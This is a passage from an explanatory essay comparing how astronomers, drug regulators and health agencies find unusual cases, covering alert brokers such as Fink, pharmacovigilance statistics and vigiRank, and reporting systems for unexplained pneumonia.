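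Fink has tried this with votes from a public Telegram channel, where a thumbs-up means anomalous and a thumbs-down means ordinary. By 27 January 2026, 31 volunteers had cast 789 votes on red-filter alerts and 744 on green ones. Eclipsing binaries were the only class with enough votes and complete agreement, and every vote on them was a thumbs-down. After retraining, most of these binaries dropped out of the top ranks. However, Pruzhinskaya and colleagues checked this on binaries that the volunteers had already voted on, so the result shows that the forest learned from the votes, but not how well it would demote binaries that nobody had seen.

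### Fink's first year

Fink's anomaly search began on 25 January 2023 and flagged a rare star on its first night. The star belongs to a class of close binaries in which a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star, pulls helium from its companion. It had become about 1,100 times brighter than usual. Within a week the team observed it with a 0.6-metre telescope, a 2.5-metre telescope and the 11-metre Southern African Large Telescope. They concluded that it was the third reliably classified member of its subtype. Tomoo Kato had already found an earlier outburst from the star on 5 January, and another astronomer had taken a spectrum the next day. Fink's alert about the second outburst led to the more detailed observations.

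Over the year the search produced 33 supernova candidates, 30 of them previously unreported, and nine new dwarf novae, two of which are uncertain classifications. A dwarf nova is also a binary containing a white dwarf, and it flares up repeatedly as gas collects around the white dwarf and then falls onto it. Ten candidates a night comes to at most 3,650 messages in a year, some of them about the same object. The search therefore found a supernova candidate or new dwarf nova at least once every 87 messages on average.

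Of the 33 supernovae, 29 had faded before Fink flagged them. ZTF had happened to take its template images while they were shining. Suppose a galaxy has a brightness of 100 and a supernova adds 20, so the template records 120. After the supernova fades, every new image records 100, and subtracting the template gives −20 each time. The resulting light curve is almost flat, which is unusual for something that is supposed to have changed, so Isolation Forest ranks it as highly anomalous.

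The events were real, but the forest detected them through a side effect of the processing. By then it was too late to take a spectrum, so the team inferred each supernova's type by fitting standard models to ZTF's older measurements, and it warns that these classifications are tentative. The late finds still have some value, as a few have good measurements from the first days after the explosion, which help to show what kind of star blew up. Seven candidates may belong to the rare superluminous class, although the fits for three of those are unreliable. The team counts the 29 among its discoveries and, in a later discussion, among the search's contaminants, and both descriptions are fair. Most such cases date from ZTF's early months, but one supernova contaminated a template as late as September 2019. Rubin's templates are still new, so its alerts will probably include similar cases.

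The other four supernovae were still visible when Fink flagged them. The most interesting, SN 2023mtp, had a smaller outburst about two and a half months before the main explosion. That outburst was about three times as luminous as the brightest ones astronomers usually see before supernovae of the most similar type. Fink flagged SN 2023mtp on 10 August 2023, around four days after its peak brightness. Astronomers took four spectra over the following two months, and no known supernova matched all of them. The team also compared the light curve with 228,016 simulated explosions and found no satisfactory fit.

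Some flags took much longer to resolve. In October 2023, Fink flagged a star that had brightened and then stayed bright for almost four years. The team first catalogued it as a young star of the FU Orionis type, which brightens as large amounts of gas fall onto it. Infrared measurements and spectra taken 17 months later, in March 2025, suggested instead that it was a young star whose light passes through shifting clouds of dust, but the team could not rule out several other explanations.

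### Results from other searches

ALeRCE, another broker, used six detection algorithms. It divided objects into 15 subclasses and had 12 experts inspect the ten most anomalous candidates in each. They judged 7 of the 150, or 4.7%, to be scientifically interesting. One was a star torn apart by a black hole, and another was a case of microlensing, in which an object's gravity briefly magnifies the light of a star behind it.

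The broker Lasair trained three autoencoders, the kind of network that CMS uses to find unusual collisions. One worked from summary features of the light curves, one from images and one from the light curves themselves. The team treated 2,987 standard supernovae as ordinary and 156 other objects as anomalous. During training, no two networks identified the same anomaly, which suggests that what a search finds depends heavily on the data its model receives, and that a broker running only one of the three would have missed everything the other two found. The final models flagged 206 objects in 25 days of ZTF alerts, or about eight a day. That figure isn't comparable to ALeRCE's seven, because it counts flags before experts had judged them.

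Once a third broker, ANTARES, has identified an anomaly, it also searches for other objects with similar properties, a step well suited to escalation. Its team reported 325 transients (objects that appear and then fade), observed between 2018 and 2021, that were missing from earlier catalogues.

SNAD ran the clearest large-scale test of Active Anomaly Discovery, using it to search about 26.5 million ZTF light curves for supernovae. The team inspected 2,100 outliers by eye and found 104 supernova-like objects, 57 of them previously unreported. That is only 5% of the outliers inspected, but 2,100 light curves chosen at random would probably have contained none, unless the search missed thousands of others. In a narrower search of about 14 million objects, SNAD started from eight confirmed superluminous supernovae and used a related algorithm called PineForest. The team inspected 120 candidates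 and found eight likely superluminous supernovae, two of them new.

SNAD also found a use for the artefacts. Its experts labelled them as they went, and the team trained a real-bogus classifier on the labels and gave its output to the anomaly search as an extra feature. This greatly reduced the number of artefacts among the outliers in the regions where artefacts had been most common. The team later ran a search in which artefacts were the target, and collected 1,127 images of them for training other systems. (Whether the highest-ranked anomalies make the best training examples in general is a separate question, which comes up later.)

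Astronomaly is a program for finding unusual objects in almost any kind of astronomical data. A user scores how interesting each object is, and the program moves similar ones up or down its list. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (Lochner, 2026) reviews the results. Astronomaly's best-known find is SAURON, an uneven ring of radio emission in data from the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa. SAURON resembles no known source and its physics is still unexplained, though it may be left over from a merger of two supermassive black holes. Astronomers have also used Astronomaly on nearly four million images of galaxies.

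Better models can make this kind of search harder. Simple measurements of a galaxy's shape tend to place odd galaxies at the edges of the data, where Isolation Forest finds them easily. Deep neural networks group similar objects more effectively, but Lochner found that they often put the odd galaxies in a tight cluster in the middle of the data, where Isolation Forest does not score them as unusual. An earlier attempt with light curves had a related problem. The researchers used a deep network to predict each new measurement and planned to flag any object that departed from the prediction, but the network was so flexible that it could fit almost anything.

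A newer version, Astronomaly: Protege, therefore skips the anomaly score and learns directly from the user which objects are interesting. This suits a scientist who knows roughly what to look for. It is riskier for finding something completely unforeseen, because the user's earlier ratings may teach the system to rank the new object low. Lochner argues that Protege can learn in a fairly general way what counts as interesting and suggest objects the user would not have considered.

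SNAD divides anomalies into phenomena that no theory predicted, phenomena that theory predicted but nobody has confirmed, and rare examples of known types. Almost all of the finds above belong to the last group. SAURON may belong to the first, and SN 2023mtp is at least hard to explain. Nobody knows how many anomalies the projects missed, because there is no complete list of what was in the data.

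### Moving objects and the four-measurement minimum

Many objects look like anomalies only because they move. In the first months of Fink's search, a large share of the flags were asteroids, most of them already known. An asteroid looks like a new source at one position, but has usually moved on by the next image. A nearby star that crosses the sky quickly will have moved since ZTF made its template image, so subtracting the template leaves a false change each time the telescope returns. One such star, G 260-1, reached Fink's top ten under two identifiers.

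Fink excludes most asteroids by scoring an alert only if it has at least four measurements in a filter. Most asteroids are detected only once at any one position, so they have too few measurements. Fast-moving stars have enough to be scored, so they remain among the contaminants.

The rule also delays scores for real events, because a new source has to build up the measurements that a star varying for weeks already has. If a telescope photographs the same area through each filter every second night, the fourth measurement arrives on the seventh night, so a source that fades within three or four days never gets a score. Kilonovae, the explosions that follow collisions between neutron stars, can fade from visible light in about that time, and astronomers have confirmed only about a dozen of them. The rule therefore works well for slow events like most supernovae but can miss some of the rarest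 ones. Finding those would require a separate search that accepts fewer measurements and more false alarms.

Moving objects are contaminants in some searches and targets in others. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) describes a search for unknown asteroids in Rubin alerts from eleven nights in July and October 2026, obtained through Fink. Rubin tags known asteroids, so new ones have to be among the untagged alerts. The main contaminants in this search are stationary objects. A variable star that appears several times in one night can look just like a slowly moving asteroid, so the authors remove such stars before running their classifier.

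### Disagreement among experts

The volunteers who voted on Fink's candidates often disagreed, and most types of object received both "anomalous" and "ordinary" votes. Dwarf novae were the most common type both among objects voted anomalous and among those voted ordinary. Someone who studies dwarf novae may want to hear about every new one, while someone looking for new kinds of explosion has already seen many.

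Pruzhinskaya and colleagues give two reasons for such disagreement in their account of SNAD. Experts know different things, so a supernova specialist might overlook an odd feature in a pulsating star's light curve that a specialist in those stars would spot. They also have different aims. Flares on small red stars are familiar, but SNAD searched more than 35 million light curves for them and catalogued 134, because astronomers want to know how such stars might affect life on the planets around them.

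This makes it hard to train one forest on everyone's votes. If half of the volunteers vote dwarf novae up and half vote them down, the votes partly cancel, and the ranking may suit neither group. Fink's developers plan to give each expert a personal model instead. That should send more dwarf novae to the people who want them, but an object that matches nobody's interests could reach no one. To reduce this risk, a broker could reserve a few places in each night's list for the objects that the original, untrained forest ranks highest.

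## How do drug regulators decide which unexpected reports to investigate?

Like astronomers, drug regulators have far more candidates than experts to investigate them. But a telescope measures everything in its field of view, whereas a drug-safety database contains only what people choose to report. Most of its contents are spontaneous reports, which doctors, pharmacists and patients send in when they suspect that a medicine caused harm. They don't need proof, so a doctor can report a cough that began after a patient started a new cancer drug, even if the patient may simply have caught a cold.

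Regulators accept such weak evidence because clinical trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including no cases. Countries began sharing their reports in 1968, when the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a monitoring programme in response to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects.

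The European database, EudraVigilance, received 1,765,581 reports in 2025 about medicines already in use, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Many reports add information to earlier ones, so the total covers about 1.13 million individual cases.

### Comparing one drug with all the others

Software searches these reports for drugs and reactions that appear together more often than expected. Suppose a database holds a million reports, of which 1,000 name a particular drug. Ten of those 1,000 mention liver failure, as do 999 of the 999,000 reports for all other drugs. Liver failure makes up 1% of the drug's reports and 0.1% of the rest, so the proportional reporting ratio is

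(10/1,000) ÷ (999/999,000) = 10.

This ratio is calculated only from reports. The 1,000 reports could come from 10,000 people who took the drug or from 10 million, so a ratio of 10 does not mean the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely.

The ratio is also unstable when there are few reports. If chance alone would produce 0.1 reports of some pair, a single report is already ten times the expected number. The information component, a measure that many safety databases use, reduces this problem by adding half a report to both counts:

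IC = log2((observed + 0.5)/(expected + 0.5)).

Here "observed" is the number of reports that name both the drug and the reaction. "Expected" is the number there would be if the two were unrelated, which is the number of reports naming the drug times the number naming the reaction, divided by the total number of reports. For the liver-failure example, this is 1,000 × 1,009/1,000,000, or about 1. An IC of 0 means the pair appears as often as expected, and each extra point means the ratio of observed to expected reports roughly doubles.

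Analysts usually judge a pair by the lower end of a 95% interval around the IC. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* (2026), a study of side effects from an eye drop, gives a common approximation:

lower bound = IC − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^(−3/2).

All the pairs in this table have a raw ratio of 10:

| Observed | Expected | IC | Lower bound |
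|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.32 | −2.46 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.84 | −0.76 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.81 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.26 | 2.93 |

A typical rule flags a pair when the lower bound rises above 0. At a tenfold ratio, this takes three reports.

The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of formula, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). A very low threshold produces more flags than anyone can investigate, while a very high one delays or prevents the discovery of real reactions. The guideline recommends reducing false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a drug that raises a risk only slightly will never produce a high ratio. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) adds that no algorithm has consistently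 outperformed the others across databases, and that precision falls as a drug ages and reports of all kinds accumulate.

The comparison with other drugs can also hide a real reaction. Suppose a second product adds 10,000 reports of liver failure to the database. The reaction now appears in 10,999 of the 1,009,000 reports for other drugs, or 1.09%. The first drug's ratio drops from 10 to 0.9, although nothing about that drug has changed. Specialists call this masking. A joint working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and national regulators has studied whether the large number of COVID-19 vaccine reports had this effect.

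### From a flag to a new warning

After software flags a pair, people decide whether to investigate it. In 2025 the software produced 14,555 monitoring reports on 2,799 active substances, at intervals of one, three or six months. The EMA screens medicines that the EU has authorised centrally, and the member states divide the others among themselves.

A reviewer at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) or a national regulator first has to validate the signal by checking that the evidence is strong enough to suggest a new link between a drug and a reaction, or a new aspect of a known one. The EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) lists what to look for. The reviewer removes duplicates, checks whether the leaflet already mentions the reaction, and reads the cases for signs that the drug caused it. The reviewer considers whether the reaction started at a plausible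 time, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and came back when they took it again, and whether the patient had another illness that could explain it.

A validated signal then needs confirmation, which means only that the safety committee should discuss it, not that the drug has been shown to cause the reaction. For a centrally authorised medicine, the committee member responsible for it decides within 30 days whether to confirm the signal. For other medicines, a lead member state usually decides.

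The committee, known as PRAC, then assesses the signal using all available evidence, such as trials, published cases and health records. It often asks the drug's developer for more data. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), the developer usually has two months to respond and the committee another 60 days to assess the response. The committee can act sooner if the risk is urgent.

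The EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. Of these, 68% came from screening EudraVigilance, 27% from scientific literature and 4% from other regulators. The staff closed 894 without validating them, kept 99 under observation and were still working on 175 at the end of the year. The remaining 33, or 2.7%, reached the committee. National regulators validated another 27, which brought the committee's total to 60. There is no count of the potential signals that national regulators reviewed, so the share that reaches the committee across the whole system is unknown.

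Of the 60 signals, 26 led to new product information for doctors and patients. The committee considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12, was still evaluating 21 at the end of the year, and referred one to a wider review of the product's benefits and risks. The confirmed signals varied greatly in seriousness. Several cancer drugs gained a warning about skin reactions around tattoos, and clozapine, an antipsychotic, gained one about appendicitis.

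One of the 26 was a testing artefact. Enzalutamide, a prostate cancer drug, can interfere with a laboratory test for digoxin, a heart drug, so that the test shows more digoxin in the blood than there is. Although the high readings were laboratory errors, it would have been wrong for a reviewer to dismiss them, because a doctor who trusts the test might cut a dose that the patient needs.

### When companies joined the search

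Between February 2018 and 2025, the EU ran a pilot scheme to increase the number of people who escalate signals. It required the makers of some medicines to search EudraVigilance themselves and notify regulators of any signal they had validated. Citeline's *EU Safety Signal Detection Pilot Extended Again*, a trade-press article, reported that the scheme covered about 300 substances and described it as producing few signals for a lot of work.

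Companies sent 61 of these notifications in almost eight years. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one, which the committee evaluated in 2023. That confirmation rate is low given that the companies had checked each signal before sending it.

The 61 notifications probably exclude some of the best signals that companies found, because companies could also raise concerns in other ways. They reported urgent problems separately, and could put a less urgent signal in a periodic safety report or apply directly to change the leaflet.

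The more important limitation of the European pilot was that companies were searching a database that regulators already searched, and companies could see fewer details of cases reported by others. By contrast, the astronomers' broker Lasair found different anomalies with its three networks because each received different data. Companies do have evidence from their own trials, which the committee can request once it is assessing a signal. Some members of the joint working group want to involve companies earlier, while regulators are still validating a signal, so that the companies can produce extra evidence in parallel.

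National regulators contributed far more than the companies, with 27 of the 60 confirmed signals in 2025. The comparison isn't fair, because national regulators have their own databases and are responsible for many medicines that the EMA does not screen. But it suggests that new people are most useful when they cover medicines or evidence that nobody else is monitoring.

A regulation that took effect in August 2025 ended the pilot. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) explains that all companies with medicines on the European market must now monitor EudraVigilance as an additional source. They no longer send regulators a notification for each validated signal, but they must still report urgent problems within three working days. The EMA asks companies not to report less urgent matters this way, so that the channel is not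 overloaded.

### vigiRank

A count treats a one-line report and a detailed case history as equals, while a human reviewer gives much more weight to the case history. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains the WHO's global database, VigiBase, has built some of this judgement into its ranking. Its program, vigiRank, combines five features of the reports on a drug and a reaction:

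- whether the pair appears disproportionately often
- how many reports are nearly complete
- how many arrived in the past three years
- how many include a written account of the case
- how many countries have more reports of the pair than expected

Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, work through an invented pair with eight reports. The pair appears disproportionately often, and four countries have more reports of it than expected. Three of the reports are nearly complete, three are recent and three include a written account. The program converts each feature into a number, multiplies it by a weight estimated from past data, and adds the results to a starting value of −3.45. The total for this pair is −1.45, and the final score is

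1/(1 + e^1.45) = 0.19.

The highest possible score is 0.34. A pair that appears disproportionately often but has none of the other features scores 0.023, so the ordinary statistic has little influence by itself.

The centre began using vigiRank for its routine searches in 2014. In the first search, staff reviewed pairs of new drugs and serious reactions that had no more than 30 reports and came from at least two countries, starting with the highest score. Caster and colleagues compared the results with those from 2009 to 2013, when staff reviewed similar pairs as soon as the lower bound of the IC rose above 0.

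| | vigiRank | IC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assessments | 194 | 1,592 |
| In-depth assessments | 18 | 215 |
| Signals | 6 | 19 |
| Initial assessments per signal | 32 | 84 |
| In-depth assessments per signal | 3 | 11 |

The share of initial assessments that ended in a signal rose from 1.2% to 3.1%. The pairs that staff sent for in-depth assessment were also much more likely to be signals, although the share they sent did not increase. In-depth assessment takes the most expert time, so this was probably the larger time saving.

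The size of the improvement is uncertain because the vigiRank group contained only six signals. The comparison also favours vigiRank, because staff reviewed only the pairs near the top of its list but reviewed every pair that crossed the threshold under the older method. If they had continued down the vigiRank list to 1,592 pairs, the share of signals would probably have fallen. The centre had also changed its staff and working methods in the meantime, although Caster and colleagues argue this should have had little effect on the final decisions. Nobody could measure how many real reactions each method missed.

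The choice of features and weights also makes the program best at finding reactions that many countries report well. A faulty batch sold in a single country, or a reaction in a place where doctors fill in forms badly, would get a low score even if the problem was real.

Other databases need their own versions because the weights come from VigiBase. A European version could use the completeness score for EudraVigilance reports that *Vigi4Eudra-score* (2026) describes. That score was developed because the growing number of reports makes it harder for experts to assess cases individually.

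### A few striking cases

Some reports deserve attention before any pattern appears. Medicines are the usual cause of certain conditions, such as Stevens–Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels away, so even a single report of one is quite likely to reflect a real reaction. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps a list of these conditions, called designated medical events, and its staff review reports of them whatever the statistics show. The EMA's *Signal management* page describes the list as a safety net. The lower-bound rule alone would never flag a single report when 0.1 were expected.

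A list of known conditions cannot include a syndrome that nobody has described, and doctors encountered such a syndrome in 2021. In early March several European countries paused the use of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. By 10 March the EMA knew of 30 people with clots among about five million who had received the vaccine. Clots are common, so this total was no higher than one would expect in the general population.

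The combination of symptoms worried the clinicians. Their patients had clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, but also had very few platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. People normally associate low platelets with bleeding. In April 2021 Nina Schultz and colleagues described five Norwegian health workers, aged 32 to 54, who had fallen ill seven to ten days after their first dose. Three of them died. All five had high levels of an antibody that attacks a platelet protein, which gave the doctors a plausible mechanism for the illness. The same kind of antibody causes a rare reaction to heparin, a blood thinner, but none of the five had taken heparin before they fell ill.

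On 7 April the EMA's safety committee concluded that the syndrome should be listed as a very rare side effect. It had reviewed 86 cases of clots in the veins of the brain or abdomen, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people who had received the vaccine.

The signal was in the combination of symptoms. Software that counted all clots together would have missed it, just as Isolation Forest cannot find an oddly coloured star if no feature measures colour. The clinicians examined the patients, ordered further tests and compared notes with colleagues, which is much closer to escalation than to statistical screening. They also had an advantage over most people who send in a report, because so many patients received the same product within a few weeks.

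In 2025 a vaccine signal went through the formal process when the safety committee evaluated reports of elderly people who had needed hospital treatment after receiving a live vaccine against chikungunya, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. The European Medicines Agency says EudraVigilance played a central role in the assessment. No other signal that year led to a wider review of a product.

### Missing, duplicate and prompted reports

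Many drug reactions are never reported. A doctor may not suspect the drug or may be too busy to report the reaction, and patients may not know that they can report it themselves. In 2025, European patients and consumers sent 113,300 reports, 11% fewer than the year before.

If people underreported every reaction to every drug at the same rate, the ratios would not change, but the flags could still disappear. Suppose four out of five reports in the liver-failure example had never arrived. There would be two reports against an expected 0.2, so the ratio would still be about 10. But the lower bound would fall from about 1.7 to −0.76, and the software would not flag the pair.

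Under-reporting varies from place to place, as the clotting cases suggest. Norway had vaccinated roughly 130,000 people when its five cases appeared, a rate of about one in 26,000. The 86 cases among 25 million people are a rate of about one in 290,000. Some of this difference may be due to chance or to the Norwegians being younger, but doctors elsewhere had probably also missed cases or not reported them.

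Duplicates have the opposite effect, because one patient can look like three if a hospital, a patient and a company all report the same case. If about 0.1 reports were expected, counting a single report three times would raise the lower bound from −2.46 to about 0.5 and trigger a flag. EMA staff assessed 202,820 possible pairs of duplicates in 2025 and created 106,666 merged records. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses a program called vigiMatch to score pairs of reports, adding points for details that match and subtracting points for details that differ. Pairs that score above a threshold are treated as suspected duplicates. The centre set the threshold by comparing known duplicates with random pairs.

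Some duplicate reports come from medical journals, because several companies may sell the same substance and each must report any published case. Since 2015 an EMA service has entered many of these cases for the companies, so that each case appears only once. It had entered more than 58,000 cases by the end of 2025.

Publicity can produce a flag even when all the reports are genuine. Suppose a news story links our example drug to liver failure and prompts 30 more people who took it to report liver failure they would not otherwise have reported. The drug now has 40 such reports out of 1,030, and its ratio jumps from 10 to about 39, although no more patients have fallen ill. If the story had doubled reports of every kind for that drug, the ratio would have stayed at 10. The calculation doesn't use the reports' dates or written accounts, which often allow a reviewer to spot the effect of a news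 story.

Reports prompted by publicity may still be useful. Publicity about the clotting syndrome probably led doctors to recognise real cases they would otherwise have missed. Regulators need to know what prompted a report, but they can't discard every report that arrives after a news story.

### What AI can do with the reports

During the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Quantitative vaccine safety surveillance with VigiLyze* warned national centres that searching for signals case by case might no longer be feasible. The same problem has increased interest in software that reads and sorts reports.

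The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), whose guidance has shaped drug-safety practice for decades, convened regulators, companies and academics to agree on principles for using AI. It published them on 4 December 2025 in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*. The group asks organisations to match their safeguards to the risk of each use, keep people in charge, test that a system is valid and robust, and be open about how it works and performs. It also sets out principles on privacy, fairness and accountability. The report's worked examples include language models that extract data from case reports, software that finds duplicates, and a method that automatically dismisses false positive signals.

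The last example needs extra care, since a wrongly dismissed signal may never reach a person. CIOMS's *Working Group XIV* warns on its project page that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could remove the value that people add. Individual reports contain enough detail for an expert to judge whether a drug caused the reaction, and the group regards this as the system's particular strength.

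Niklas Norén, head of research at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, helped lead the writing of the CIOMS report. In the Drug Safety Matters podcast interview *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2*, he explains why accuracy is a misleading measure for rare cases. If one report in 1,000 needs urgent attention, a program that marks none as urgent is 99.9% accurate. Developers often add urgent cases to a test set so that there are enough to count, but then the results no longer apply to the real stream of reports, where most flags may be false alarms. Norén recommends running a pilot on an organisation's own data and closely examining examples of what the system missed, flagged wrongly and got right.

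Norén has also become less strict about explanations. Before the project, he would have said that a signal-detection system must be able to explain its output because a person has to interpret it. He still leans that way, but would now consider an unexplained system if human assessment had often shown that the cases it highlighted were real signals. Such a track record is a reasonable basis for deciding which reports to read first, but a weaker one for deciding which to leave unread, because it isn't evidence about the cases the system passed over.

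In 2025, the EMA's joint working group piloted automatic literature review and automatic case adjudication, in which software judges individual cases. The annual report gives no error rates for the pilots, so it does not show whether the software overlooked any important cases.

Even a few misses could matter. One pair in the earlier table had three reports against an expected 0.3. If a language model wrongly set aside one of the three, the lower bound would fall from 0.06 to −0.95 and the pair would no longer be flagged. A model that summarised the Norwegian cases as "blood clot after vaccination" could have done more damage, because it would have left out the low platelets. Developers can test for such omissions by giving a model reports from before regulators recognised a reaction and checking whether its summaries keep the details that later proved important. They should also have experts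 read a random sample of the reports that the model ranked lowest, where overlooked cases would otherwise stay hidden.

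## How do health agencies notice a disease that has no name yet?

A new infection has no name and no laboratory test, so health agencies cannot count reports of it the way drug regulators count reports that name a drug and a reaction. Instead, they ask doctors to report illnesses they cannot explain, and they search the news for illnesses that nobody has reported to them. Laboratories can also sequence the genetic material in a patient's sample, which may identify a virus that nobody thought to look for.

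### Negative test results

Most laboratory tests for viruses use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). The test contains primers, short pieces of DNA that attach to one stretch of a virus's genetic code. Enzymes then copy that stretch until there is enough to detect. If the sample contains a different virus, the primers have nothing to attach to and the result is negative. A sample from a healthy person also tests negative, as does a badly stored sample from a sick person.

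A skin classifier that can identify only 26 conditions labels an unfamiliar rash as one of them. A PCR test comes back negative for a virus it wasn't designed to detect, which is more accurate than a wrong label but easy to mistake for good news. In Wuhan, laboratories tested early COVID-19 patients for 26 common respiratory pathogens and found none of them.

Negative test results can delay an investigation even when the virus is not new, as happened in a 2026 outbreak. In April, people in Ituri, a northeastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, began dying of what looked like Ebola. According to Michigan Public (2026), the provincial laboratory ran the first samples on 30 April using GeneXpert, an automated machine, and they tested negative, as did more samples a couple of weeks later. WHO (2026) counts 20 negative samples from one health zone. Officials then sent samples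 to Kinshasa, hundreds of miles away, where a different PCR test found an Ebola-type virus on 15 May. Sequencing identified it as Bundibugyo virus, which had caused outbreaks in 2007 and 2012.

The GeneXpert test detects only one species of Ebola virus, the one that prompted most of the outbreak responses that shaped today's tests. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) adds that the machine runs only kits that its manufacturer has made and validated. The laboratory therefore could not simply load a broader test.

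The deaths gave officials a reason to keep looking. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) reports that on 5 May WHO received an alert about an "unknown illness" with high mortality that had killed four health workers within four days. An alert like this does not require a positive test. A rapid response team investigated on 13 May, and when the government declared an outbreak two days later, there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths. WHO's *Alert and response* page lists 11,197 confirmed cases in the DRC by 11 November, 5,471 of them fatal.

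The test was only one cause of the delay. WHO also blames low suspicion among health workers and other infections with similar symptoms, and fighting in the province made it hard to move samples and staff. (WHO describes a four-week gap between the first patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation, but the dates it gives are less than three weeks apart.)

A partial remedy is a test for a whole family of viruses. One kit that laboratories in the DRC can run on another machine, RadiOne, detects five Ebola species without telling them apart. A positive result is enough to isolate the patient and send the sample on. In *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, Nuzzo (2026) calls for more tests of this kind and for regional sequencing capacity. She argues that if the world struggles to deploy tests for a virus it has known for nearly two decades, it will probably do worse with a new one. A family-wide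 test would still miss a virus from outside the family.

### China's category for unexplained pneumonia

China created a reporting category for unexplained illness in 2004, after the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a then-unknown coronavirus. The Pneumonia of Unknown Etiology (PUE) system asks doctors to report any illness without a known cause that meets four criteria:

- a fever above 38 °C
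- pneumonia on an X-ray or scan
- a low or normal white blood cell count, or a low count of lymphocytes (one type of white cell), early in the illness
- no improvement, or a decline, after three to five days of standard antimicrobial treatment

The last two criteria help exclude ordinary bacterial pneumonia, which usually raises the white cell count and responds to antibiotics. A doctor who has run out of tests can still report the case under this category. The doctor tells a supervisor, who tells the department's director, who can refer the case to a committee of experts in the hospital. If the committee reports the case, the local center for disease control (CDC) investigates and collects samples.

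Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, measured how often this happened. For three months in 2016, a trained officer in each of two large hospitals in Anhui province checked every day for patients who met the definition. If a patient did not yet qualify, the officer reviewed their records twice more over the following days, because the last criterion takes time to assess. Of 2,619 patients admitted with acute respiratory infections, 335 (13%) met the definition, but the national system received no reports of any of them.

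The officers asked the responsible doctors why. In 76% of 307 interviews, the doctor had not known about the system, and in 53% the doctor had not understood the definition. Only 81 doctors took part, so some are counted several times. No doctor at the general hospital in Lu'an had heard of the system, compared with just over half at the infectious disease hospital in Fuyang, which had treated patients with avian influenza. After not knowing of the system, the most common reason in Fuyang was that the doctor did not think the patient met the definition. No national training course had been held since 2008.

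One patient with severe pneumonia that was not improving did get through the hospital's three steps, and the expert committee's report led the local CDC to test a sample for influenza. The negative result ended the investigation even though the cause was still unknown, and nobody entered the case in the national system. The standard protocol made this likely. Laboratories tested for avian influenza and added tests for SARS and MERS (another coronavirus disease) only if the patient belonged to a cluster or had a relevant travel history, so a new virus could have passed through every step and produced only negative results.

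Better training alone could have made the system unworkable. Xiang and colleagues estimate that full reporting from China's more than 20,000 hospitals would produce hundreds of thousands of cases a year, far more than anyone could investigate. China had a similar problem on a smaller scale in 2013, during an outbreak of H7N9 avian influenza, when the authorities let doctors report directly without the committee's approval. They received 1,118 reports in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years, so the weekly rate was more than a hundred times higher than usual. The reports quickly strained laboratories and investigators, and the authorities brought the committees back.

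A new virus and an ordinary one that nobody has tested for can both meet the definition. What patients have in common can help to tell the two apart. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a hospital's patients works at a certain market, and that the hospital has 30 unexplained pneumonia cases. If the cases were unrelated, the hospital should expect 0.03 market workers among them, and the chance of four or more would be about one in 37 million.

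A hospital can make this comparison only if someone asks patients where they work and whom they have met. In the pilot, fewer than one in ten records showed whether the patient had been in contact with animals or with anyone with a respiratory illness. When the officers asked, 20% of patients reported recent contact with animals and 19% reported being close to someone with a similar illness.

Interviews from 2024 and 2025 suggest that many of these problems remain. For *Qualitative study on influencing factors in the surveillance and reporting of pneumonia* (2026), Qi, Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians, 13 hospital administrators and 10 CDC staff in Chongqing and in Jingzhou, Hubei province. The three main barriers were a case definition that was not specific enough, complex reporting procedures, and a lack of information technology and incentives. Only one of the 307 interviews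 in 2016 had mentioned complexity, perhaps because few doctors had ever started the procedure. The new study is too small to show how often doctors now report, but it suggests that a narrower definition and less paperwork would help, as well as more training.

### Clinicians in Wuhan

The date of the first COVID-19 case is disputed. The Wuhan authorities dated it to 8 December 2019, and a paper in *The Lancet* dated it to 1 December. Later press reports mentioned a patient from 17 November. The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey argues that the 8 December patient, an accountant, had a dental problem that day and didn't develop a fever until the 16th. The Los Angeles Times' *A timeline of COVID-19's first weeks in Wuhan* (2021) summarizes Worobey's reconstruction, in which the first patients with links to the Huanan seafood market were in hospital by 10 December.

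About two weeks later, Zhang Jixian, who ran the respiratory department at a provincial hospital in Wuhan, saw a couple whose lung scans had the same hazy patches. Accounts differ on whether this was 26 or 27 December. She insisted on scanning their son, who had no symptoms of pneumonia, and found the patches in his lungs too. A worker from the market had a similar scan. On 27 December the hospital reported the four cases to the district CDC and warned that the disease was probably contagious.

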